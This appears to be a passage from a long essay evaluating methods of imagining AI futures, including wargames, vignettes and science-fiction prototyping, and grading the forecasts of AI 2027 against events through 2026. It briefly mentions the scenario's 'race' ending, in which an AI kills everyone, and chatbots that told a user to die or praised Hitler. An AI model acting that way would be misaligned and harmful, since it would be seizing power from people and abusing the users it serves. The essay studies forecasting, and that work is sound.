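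Players had to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, they were supposed to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. Players who always did the most likely thing would make the future too predictable, because real leaders sometimes do unlikely things.

These games produced such varied stories that it was hard to compare them, so the designers added fixed roles and rules. The result became *Intelligence Rising*. In the 2019 version, eight players form four pairs:

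- the president and defence minister of China
- the president and defence secretary of the United States
- the chief executive and head of the AI lab at Tencent, the Chinese technology company
- the chief executive and head of the AI lab at Alphabet, Google's parent company

Each turn, the teams negotiate and then choose their actions, some public and some secret. A government might regulate a product or spy on a rival, and a company might lobby a government or hire away another company's researchers. Teams also assign their AI "talent" to projects on a technology tree, a chart on which players must complete earlier technologies before starting later ones. Finished technologies unlock new products and military capabilities.

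Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. With *n* dice, the chance is

1 − (5/6)ⁿ

or 42% with three dice and 67% with six. Doubling the talent raises the chance by much less than double, so a team has to decide whether to concentrate on one technology or spread its people over several. A rival that knows how many dice a team has can estimate how close it is to success, which is a reason to work in secret.

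The designers also track "world chaos", which covers harms such as governments neglecting inequality or climate change because AI has distracted them. After the game, the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players discuss what surprised them and which outcomes they found unrealistic. The game takes four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that the designers had tried hard to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work".

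One online game gives an idea of how quickly things can go wrong. The United States persuaded the other three teams to stop most research into more capable AI. Companies not controlled by any player continued their research, and China built up a large advantage in cyberattack. The American team quietly agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, but Alphabet openly began work on human-level AI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China's coalition ended up running the world.

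Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret, but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The nuclear war therefore happened partly because the player misunderstood the rules. Real governments also misunderstand each other, but we can't conclude much about them from this mistake.

### What the designers learned, and how they know

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experiences of people who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, the technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI.

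Avin and colleagues had noticed similar patterns earlier. In almost all games, players put everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when they didn't know what it would be good for and earlier advances had caused trouble. A good outcome for everyone often required cooperation on safety. Players cooperated more easily if they started early or if an accident had frightened them.

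These are plausible hypotheses about real governments and companies, but the rules may have produced some of the behaviour. The designers made talent scarce to create competition. They also sped up technological progress, partly to make the game more dramatic, and they tell players so afterwards. In the game that ended in nuclear war, the American team's player felt that the rules allowed only one team to win or everybody to lose. A player who believes that will probably race, even if they would not do so in office.

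The 43 games also provide less evidence than 43 independent games would, because they shared a design and a small group of facilitators. If the rules encourage racing, they do so in every game. The players also may not resemble the people they play. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but little idea of what the head of an AI lab does day to day.

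The best evidence for role-play comes from outside AI. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in real conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted very poorly when they worked alone and had to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Groups who played the people involved and negotiated with each other were much more accurate. They could watch how the opponents responded to each other, which is hard for one person to work out alone.

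The researchers could measure this because they knew how each conflict had ended, but nobody can yet check *Intelligence Rising* that way. The game also covers many years and depends on the facilitator's view of what AI can do, so a result about single decisions may not apply to it. Avin and colleagues mention a 1961 experiment in which people with identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were assigned. A player who sees more danger after playing a defence secretary may therefore have learned something about AI, or only about how defence secretaries think.

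Most players said they were satisfied with the game and would play again, and many wanted to read more. Gruetzemacher finds games more engaging in person, since online players get distracted and answer email. These findings don't show whether anyone makes better decisions after playing. Researchers could test this by giving officials a set of AI policy problems to solve, letting a random half play first, and having judges mark the answers without knowing who had played. RAi UK, a British programme on responsible AI, has adapted a large role-play of its own to collect research data and run it with the same scenarios in the UK and Australia, which at least makes it possible to compare groups.

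### Writing short futures and criticising them

A simpler method needs only writers and critics. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) asked people to write "vignettes", short and concrete histories of how AI might develop. Others criticised whatever seemed unrealistic, and the writer revised until the criticisms subsided. AI Impacts wanted to check whether abstract claims about AI, such as that it will kill everyone or that some plan will keep it safe, could be turned into believable events.

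*Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* announced a two-day online session in June 2021, organised by Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo. Participants needed no literary talent and could come just to criticise. Examples of good criticisms included asking whether the US government would do something at that point in a vignette, or why twenty nations would promise each other not to build a type of AI.

In one vignette, AI makes it easy to generate irresistible ideologies, and universities fill with believers who no longer do research. Engineers then struggle to make chips as good as the old ones, and people lose the technology that generated the ideologies. Technology stays at that level for many years, until the world is ready for science again. A critic could ask why researchers would be converted but factory workers who follow established procedures would not. The writer would then have to explain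 the difference or change the story.

The best-known result is Kokotajlo's (2021) vignette *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way up to 2026. He was aiming for the most plausible path he could describe in such detail. By the conjunction rule, even that path was very unlikely to be right throughout, but working year by year meant that each event had to follow from the last. A writer who works backwards from a dramatic ending can more easily skip a step. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he wrote his first scenario for a vignettes workshop at AI Impacts. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, whose team also used war games.

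AI Impacts hoped that a collection of vignettes would make people's thinking about the future less biased. Hirt and Markman's experiments make this hope reasonable, because explaining a second outcome corrected the overconfidence that came from explaining the first. But AI Impacts had no systematic way to choose which futures to write about. If most participants expect a catastrophe, most vignettes will describe one, however realistic each becomes. Criticism can also subside because the critics are tired or share the writer's assumptions. Neither workshop compared what participants believed before and after, so it is still unknown whether the vignettes improved anyone's judgement.

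### Science fiction on commission

Brian David Johnson, then the futurist at the chip maker Intel, proposed a method he called science fiction prototyping. An engineer builds a prototype to see how a device works, and Johnson wanted engineers to write stories to see how people would live with it. His 2011 book on the method has five steps, which one could apply to a home assistant that remembers every conversation in the house:

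1. Choose the technology and describe the world around it. A family has just bought the assistant.
2. Introduce it and let it change something. The assistant settles an argument by playing back what the father said in March.
3. Follow the effects on people. The children stop talking in the kitchen.
4. Find the point at which someone has to adapt. The mother starts holding serious conversations in the car.
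5. Ask what the story teaches. The assistant may need to forget things, and families may need a way to agree on what.

A prototype differs from an ordinary story in its last step, which is a change to the design that engineers can argue about. The company would have to test the assistant in some homes to find out whether real children would go quiet.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a related exercise in *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025). It brought together 11 filmmakers and AI researchers for a day and a half, and pairs of them turned research papers into scenes. Each scene had to include AI, but it couldn't be about whether the AI was a person or about AI as a threat. This rule steered writers away from familiar Hollywood plots, so it may have led them to possibilities that good-story bias would have hidden. But the resulting collection would be a poor guide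 to how dangerous AI is, because the organisers had ruled out stories about that danger.

People who take part in such projects sometimes report learning something specific. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote a response to a story by the novelist Paolo Bacigalupi, and said the story had "revealed an important connection in robotics law" that he had never thought of. This is better evidence than a participant's satisfaction, because Calo could write down the connection and other lawyers could check it. Wei Dai said he got the same kind of insight from Vinge. But organisers remember the successes, and one success doesn't show how many stories they had to commission to get it.

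Governments have hired writers too. In 2019 the French defence ministry announced a "Red Team" of science fiction authors to imagine threats that its own planners might miss. The writers worked with scientists and officers on scenarios of conflict set between 2030 and 2060. In one published scenario, the enemy is a nation of pirates.

The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. The public ones show that the writers could invent detailed threats. While part of the work remains secret, outsiders can hardly tell whether reading the scenarios helped officers plan better. A ministry could test this by giving some planning teams a scenario and others an ordinary briefing with the same facts, then comparing how they handle a surprise that neither document mentioned. Waiting to see which scenarios come true would run into the same problem as "A Logic Named Joe", because something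 resembling one of the stories will probably happen over thirty years.

### Experiments on technology that doesn't exist yet

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose replacing fiction's invented characters with real people. Researchers would simulate a future technology, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. As an example, they imagine that psychologists had built a mock social network before the real ones existed. Participants might have compared themselves with people who seemed better off and felt worse about themselves, and governments could have learned this while the technology was still easy to change.

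People use role-play, prototypes and simulated futures to try to solve the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and habits depend on it, which makes it hard to change.

Some of their examples are older experiments in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was either a person or a machine. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $5. A player earns the most in a single round by not cooperating when the other does, but over many rounds two players earn more if they trust each other. People cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, apparently because they thought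 it acceptable to exploit a machine.

We can learn more from the experiments than from a story about rude customers and patient robots, because participants made real choices and the researchers could compare the two groups. Suppose 60% of participants cooperate when they believe their partner is a person, and 45% when they believe it is a machine. If participants were assigned to the groups at random, the 15-point difference probably comes from what they believed about their partner.

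Other studies that Rahwan and colleagues cite provide weaker evidence, because they measured only what people said they wanted. In their own surveys on self-driving cars, they asked which people a car should save in an unavoidable crash. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they wanted the car to protect its passengers. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made over 40 million choices between pictured accidents. The researchers varied several features of the victims at once to work out how much each feature mattered. Rahwan and colleagues count a stated intention to buy a car as a behavioural measure, but many people who say they would buy something never do.

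Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge three reasons why even a careful experiment can fail to predict the future. Participants may not react as real users would, since people are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations. The real technology may turn out differently from the one imagined in the experiment. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop that way. Finally, society may change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

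To address the first problem, Rahwan and colleagues suggest making the simulation more realistic. Participants who read only a short description have to imagine the rest, and may fill the gaps with science fiction they have seen, so Yudkowsky's problem can also arise in the laboratory. Researchers can build a mock app, such as one study's app that supposedly gave recommendations from an AI chocolate maker. They can also use virtual reality or have a hidden person operate the machine. Some participants have taken orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck automatically, while experimenters watched through cameras and decided what it said. Rahwan and colleagues admit that an elaborate simulation can also push participants towards the experimenters' own idea of the future.

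Realism doesn't help with the other two problems, so they suggest choosing topics with less uncertainty: technology that already exists at least as a small prototype, effects that appear quickly enough to observe in an experiment, and changes of moderate size. An experiment could test how people behave when an app tells them that a friend is lying, but hardly how they would respond to a treatment that let people live for centuries, because participants would have to imagine a whole society that had changed with it.

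This is sensible advice, but it excludes many of the questions people most want answered about AI. Rahwan and colleagues recommend breaking AI into narrower uses, such as self-driving cars or machines that decide which patients to treat first. An afternoon's experiment can't show what happens to a country when AI does most of its research. Rahwan and colleagues mention that computer models, or AI programs standing in for people, might help explore such large changes. But researchers have to tell the simulated people how to behave, or train them on how people behaved in the past. Like Hanson's growth model, the simulation then shows what follows from those assumptions, which someone still has to check against real people.

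Rahwan and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that studies of self-driving cars informed policy recommendations and later laws, and that the work on cooperation became relevant once people started dealing with AI agents. These examples show that researchers picked useful topics, but not that their results were right about the future. Rahwan and colleagues also say it "remains to be seen" how well the methods work.

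Researchers can now begin to test this by repeating the cooperation experiments with real AI agents and with people who use such agents every day. If people still exploit the machine about as often as they did a decade ago, that will be good evidence that the early experiments predicted how people treat real agents. If the gap between 60% and 45% has shrunk to two points, or reversed, researchers will have a first estimate of how much less weight to give the next result about a machine that nobody has built.

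## How well do detailed AI scenarios such as AI 2027 hold up?

It is too early to check most role-play games and simulated futures against events, but many of the dates in two long written scenarios about AI have now passed. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, and he led the team that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both are stories, but they contain enough dates and numbers for readers to judge their accuracy.

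### The scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the 2021 scenario with four correct predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT came out: models that write out their reasoning step by step, companies using more computing power on each answer, sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on the post could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

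Kokotajlo also made mistakes, predicting some developments too late and overestimating others. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but Meta had a program that played at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda to become powerful enough to help split the internet into ideological blocs, but has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein likewise predicted what technology could do better than how it would change society.

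The favourable verdicts come from Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario, and his co-authors on *AI 2027*. The scenario is also a selected example, since people discuss it partly because it did well. Other people wrote vignettes for the same project, and a fair test of the method would have to score all of them.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses each of its AI models to help build the next. Its AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, by the end of the year. A Chinese company called DeepCent is close behind. The story has two endings: a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain carries on and its AI kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

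The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts. They also published five research supplements, one of which used a computer model to estimate when AI would automate coding. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

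Kokotajlo and colleagues call forecasting AI in 2027 an impossible task, like predicting how a third world war that year would go. They say they attempted it in such detail because writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and because specific public claims let people check years later who was right. They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

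The first reason would hold even if every date turned out to be wrong. The second only holds if someone does the checking.

### The authors mark their own predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates a "pace of progress" for each measurable prediction. If a score takes three months to reach in the scenario and six months in reality, the pace is 0.5. The paper concludes that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

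| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They chose the method that gave the lower score, which makes it harder to accuse them of grading their own predictions generously.

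Some scores for AI 2027's accuracy depend on what counts as its prediction. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the AI 2027 team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which the team had drawn incorrectly.

The worst result was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, which had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo said this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Suppose they first thought AI was speeding up research by 10% in April 2025 and would be speeding it up by 30% a year later, then decided the true figures were 0% and 20%. Uplift rises by 20 points in both cases, but subtracting the old starting figure from the new final one gives a rise of only 10 points,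 or half the predicted pace. A critic pointed out that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, since the whole story depends on AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo's explanation is reasonable, but it also means that they didn't know how large uplift was even when they published.

The descriptions in the story held up better than the numbers, though some were easy to get right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the scenario's account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it was published. AI 2027 also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die. A possible counterexample is the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and users had provoked some of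 Grok's, so the paper left the grade undecided.

A preliminary analysis in July raised the overall figure to about 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. AI progress had sped up, but part of the increase may be because they dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, which included the big miss on SWE-bench, and about late-2025 computing power.

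The part of the story set in mid-2026 did worse than the part before it. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to buying computing power. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this doesn't seem to have happened. The authors also doubted that real AI companies were as secure against criminals and disgruntled employees as OpenBrain is in the story. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, though they suspected it was a poor choice, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier.

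### Turning a score into a new date

The authors also use the grading to forecast:

new date = April 2025 + (months into the story ÷ pace)

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding about 21 months after the scenario's publication and superintelligence arrives after 33 months. If progress runs at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding after 32 months, in December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive after 51 months, in mid-2029. At 0.75 times the pace, AI would take over coding in August 2027.

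The method is simple, and it works only with a detailed scenario. But it assumes that reality will follow the story's path at a different speed, including the very fast progress at the end. The measurements so far come almost entirely from the slower part. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* felt more speculative than his 2021 scenario, because after about two years of ordinary progress "things go wild". He thought it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier scenario did in 2025.

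### An outside tracker

Someone with no connection to the authors has also been tracking 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026 the results were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%. The share rises to 27 of 44, or 61%, without the predictions that nobody could test yet, and to 27 of 31, or 87%, without the "emerging" ones as well, where the evidence is still thin. Supporters and critics could therefore cite different but accurate percentages from the same table.

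AI agents collect the evidence for the tracker, and its owner approves every change of status and publishes the sources. The tracker is not a completely independent check on the authors, because the owner compares its marks with theirs where possible. In the tracker, most predictions about capabilities were running late but several about security were early, a difference that a single average would hide. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before OpenBrain's AI does so in the story, in early 2027.

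### How other forecasters did

Todd compared the scenario with other forecasts in October 2026 and called it one of the most accurate. Some of the predictions in his review are:

| Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed December 2024 (median) | AI solves an open problem in maths, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
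| Most forecasters | METR's 80% time horizon reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd himself | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

Every prediction in the table was too slow, including the one from a scenario that many people considered absurdly fast. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and Todd reckons that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have corrected for this. Todd himself was probably too optimistic in expecting the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

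His high opinion of *AI 2027* is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests mainly on the figure of 70–90%, which comes from the people who wrote the scenario, and he adds only the revenue comparison himself. The predictions in the table are also not independent, since most of them depend on how fast AI improved. Someone who always expected rapid progress would have done well on nearly all of them, even without special understanding.

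Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 overestimated one measure and underestimated another. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%, and they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compare them with their own forecasts. On both measures, the two erred in the same direction as other forecasters or did slightly better.

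### A curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the most detailed criticism of the scenario, appeared two months after AI 2027 was published. In it, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the computer model behind the date for automated coding. The model starts from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling at regular intervals. In one version every doubling takes the same amount of time, and in the other each takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each version a probability of about 40%.

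If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings in the faster version is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Ten doublings of task length take 29 months, forty take 44, and an infinite number take 45. The curve therefore reaches tasks of any length within four years, however short the tasks were at the start. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

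titotal accepted that a curve like this could be a reasonable approximation over a short period. But the forecasters had given little reason for choosing this one out of infinitely many that rise faster than a steady doubling. They had also entered the 10% as if it were certain, although few other numbers in the model mattered as much. One of their arguments even pointed the wrong way. They said that companies now release models sooner after building them. But this would make progress look faster from outside than it is, so correcting for it gives a slower trend.

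Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew that argument, admitted that the graph they had shared did not represent the model well, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended the rest. They argued that any model has to include some guesses, because nobody has data on how AI progress behaves as AI approaches human ability, and that theirs was the least bad model available. Lifland's revised version gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coding by the end of 2027. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but objects that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places.

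The fairest judgement seems to come from a reader in the discussion, who said that if the authors choose a curve and its settings because the result feels right, the model reflects what well-informed people with a good track record expect. Those expectations have some value as evidence, but they are a different kind of evidence from a trend that anyone could extend and get the same answer.

Later data have not settled the argument. Leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research, the two versions of the curve start like this:

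| Time since start | Steady doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | nearly 10,000 hours |

After a year the curves differ by about a fifth, which is hard to detect in noisy measurements. The good match the authors reported in February 2026 therefore shows that they estimated recent progress well, but it can't show which curve AI will follow. The story's 2027 events depend mostly on which curve that is.

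### The most likely year is not the median

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive (the mode), but each of them thought a later date more likely than not. Many people took the title *AI 2027* to mean that they expected it that year. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before the scenario came out. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

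An event's most likely year can be well before its median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of the event happening by the end of that year is only 25%. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 52%.

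Writing a story one step at a time can make this worse. Suppose a plot has five steps, each most likely to take four months but with a median of seven months, because delays can add much more time than shortcuts save. An author who picks the most likely length every time will write a story that spans 20 months, but the five steps would probably take about three years.

In November 2025 the authors added a notice to the top of the AI 2027 website explaining that 2027 had been the mode, meaning the single most likely year. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, published a longer clarification of how its forecasts had changed. Both are less memorable than the title, and someone who remembers "2027" as the prediction will think the forecast failed if nothing dramatic happens that year, although most of the authors would have bet on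 that outcome from the start.

The two endings of *AI 2027* only partly correct for the effect of its vividness on readers' confidence. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second outcome makes people less confident in the first, and *AI 2027* gives readers a second outcome for humanity. But coding is automated on the same date in both branches, so readers get no alternative date for that step. *AI 2027* left a version in which progress stalls to entrants in its prize competition.

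### How the dates moved

The authors' forecasts have changed a great deal, moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
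| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change mainly to new measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the length an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This second change may have been a good judgement, but it did not follow from any measurement. At a steady four months per doubling, it brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

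In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the present speed-up, *v* is the speed-up at which coding is fully automated and *d* is the time in which the gain (*u* − 1) doubles, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*v* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 and the target at 20, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The wait is therefore 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure. METR had found only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 adds about a year to the wait. Starting from 2 but cutting the doubling time to three and a half months, a figure the team derived from the Anthropic surveys, shortens it by six months.

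The speed-up method, the old method and a third based on revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is less impressive because the inputs were personal estimates. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers to fit what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

Even in August, the ranges around these medians were wide. Lifland and colleagues each gave the dates by which they thought there was a 10% and a 90% chance of reaching the milestone. Kokotajlo's were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070.

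### The November update

In November 2026 the team published an unscheduled "Q3.5" update, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. From that estimate, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the closely related estimate of uplift had been furthest behind.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. A rival model that had given it 20% would now be at least five times as credible, relative to theirs, as it was before. The team acknowledged that the result had surprised them and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. They continued to use the model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Those gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But if only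 a few of a model's runs produce the right answer, they may do so for the wrong reasons. Simpler extrapolations, which avoid this problem, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but he later became less comfortable with it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that evidence about AI research is not evidence about everything else, because a system that can do all AI research might still lack the data to learn medicine or law. This is the usual reason people give for expecting slow progress, and METR's report doesn't address it.

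Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and by one model, doubling that power would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. He is sceptical too of Anthropic staff's estimates of how much faster AI makes them, which reached 12-fold in informal polls. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40% of headcount, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

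His last calculation is the most useful because it turns a vague feeling of being faster into a concrete choice. But it compares two different companies, and OpenAI's question was about giving up its newest models for an older one, not about giving up AI altogether.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises equally against plans that fail if this happens in 2027 and plans that fail if it doesn't. Planning for both outcomes is a better use of such a forecast than waiting to find out which forecaster is right, since the median has moved by more than two years within one year and could easily move again.

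### The same evidence, a different future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the evidence used in *AI 2027* but expect a different future. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* less than two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

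Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they disagree with Kokotajlo's team about the consequences, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They chart opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously, and complain that few people do both.

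Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone impressed by superintelligence may expect it to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they think the sceptic should go on to ask whether people can speed up drug testing without making it less safe.

They also disagree about how to interpret recent progress. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on this gap closing, because the research that OpenBrain automates includes choosing what to investigate.

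So far, events fit both accounts. AI companies' revenues and the pace of their research have grown roughly as in *AI 2027* or faster, while employment and economic growth have changed little, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. But in the story, OpenBrain's AI transforms the wider economy only after 2026, so the lack of large effects by now is little evidence against it. Evidence will distinguish the accounts better once AI can do nearly all coding. The scenario will look much stronger if agents' research papers start to satisfy expert reviewers within a few months of that point, but if reviewers are still rejecting them two years later, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right about the gap.

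In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Kokotajlo's team could be right that AI will automate AI research but wrong that superintelligence will follow within a year or that it will then quickly transform the world.

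### A story without a timetable

This scoring wouldn't work on the story of the AI Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer their plot as a prediction. The story can still be honest and useful, but events are much less likely to count against it. If AI companies lose control of a model in a completely different way, Yudkowsky and Soares can say they expected this, and if nothing has gone wrong by 2030, they can say they never gave a date.

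Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the greater risk by attaching numbers to their story, and they deserve credit for publishing their misses. But the numbers cover the path to superintelligence much better than what happens afterwards. No test score or revenue figure from 2025 or 2026 bears directly on whether OpenBrain's AI would want to kill everyone. *AI 2027* is as untested on that question as the Sable story, and a good revenue forecast shouldn't make its race ending more believable.

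## Does speculation draw attention away from problems that already exist?

People have argued about the dates in *AI 2027* for more than a year and a half. Some critics would consider this time wasted even if the scenario were sound, because the harms AI already causes need the attention more. Philosophers had much the same dispute about nanotechnology almost twenty years ago, and they gave fuller reasons than most people who now argue about AI.

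### From "if" to "then"

In the early 2000s, ethicists were debating what should happen if nanotechnology stopped people from ageing or let machines read their thoughts. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused the supporters and the opponents of these technologies of the same mistake. His argument goes roughly like this:

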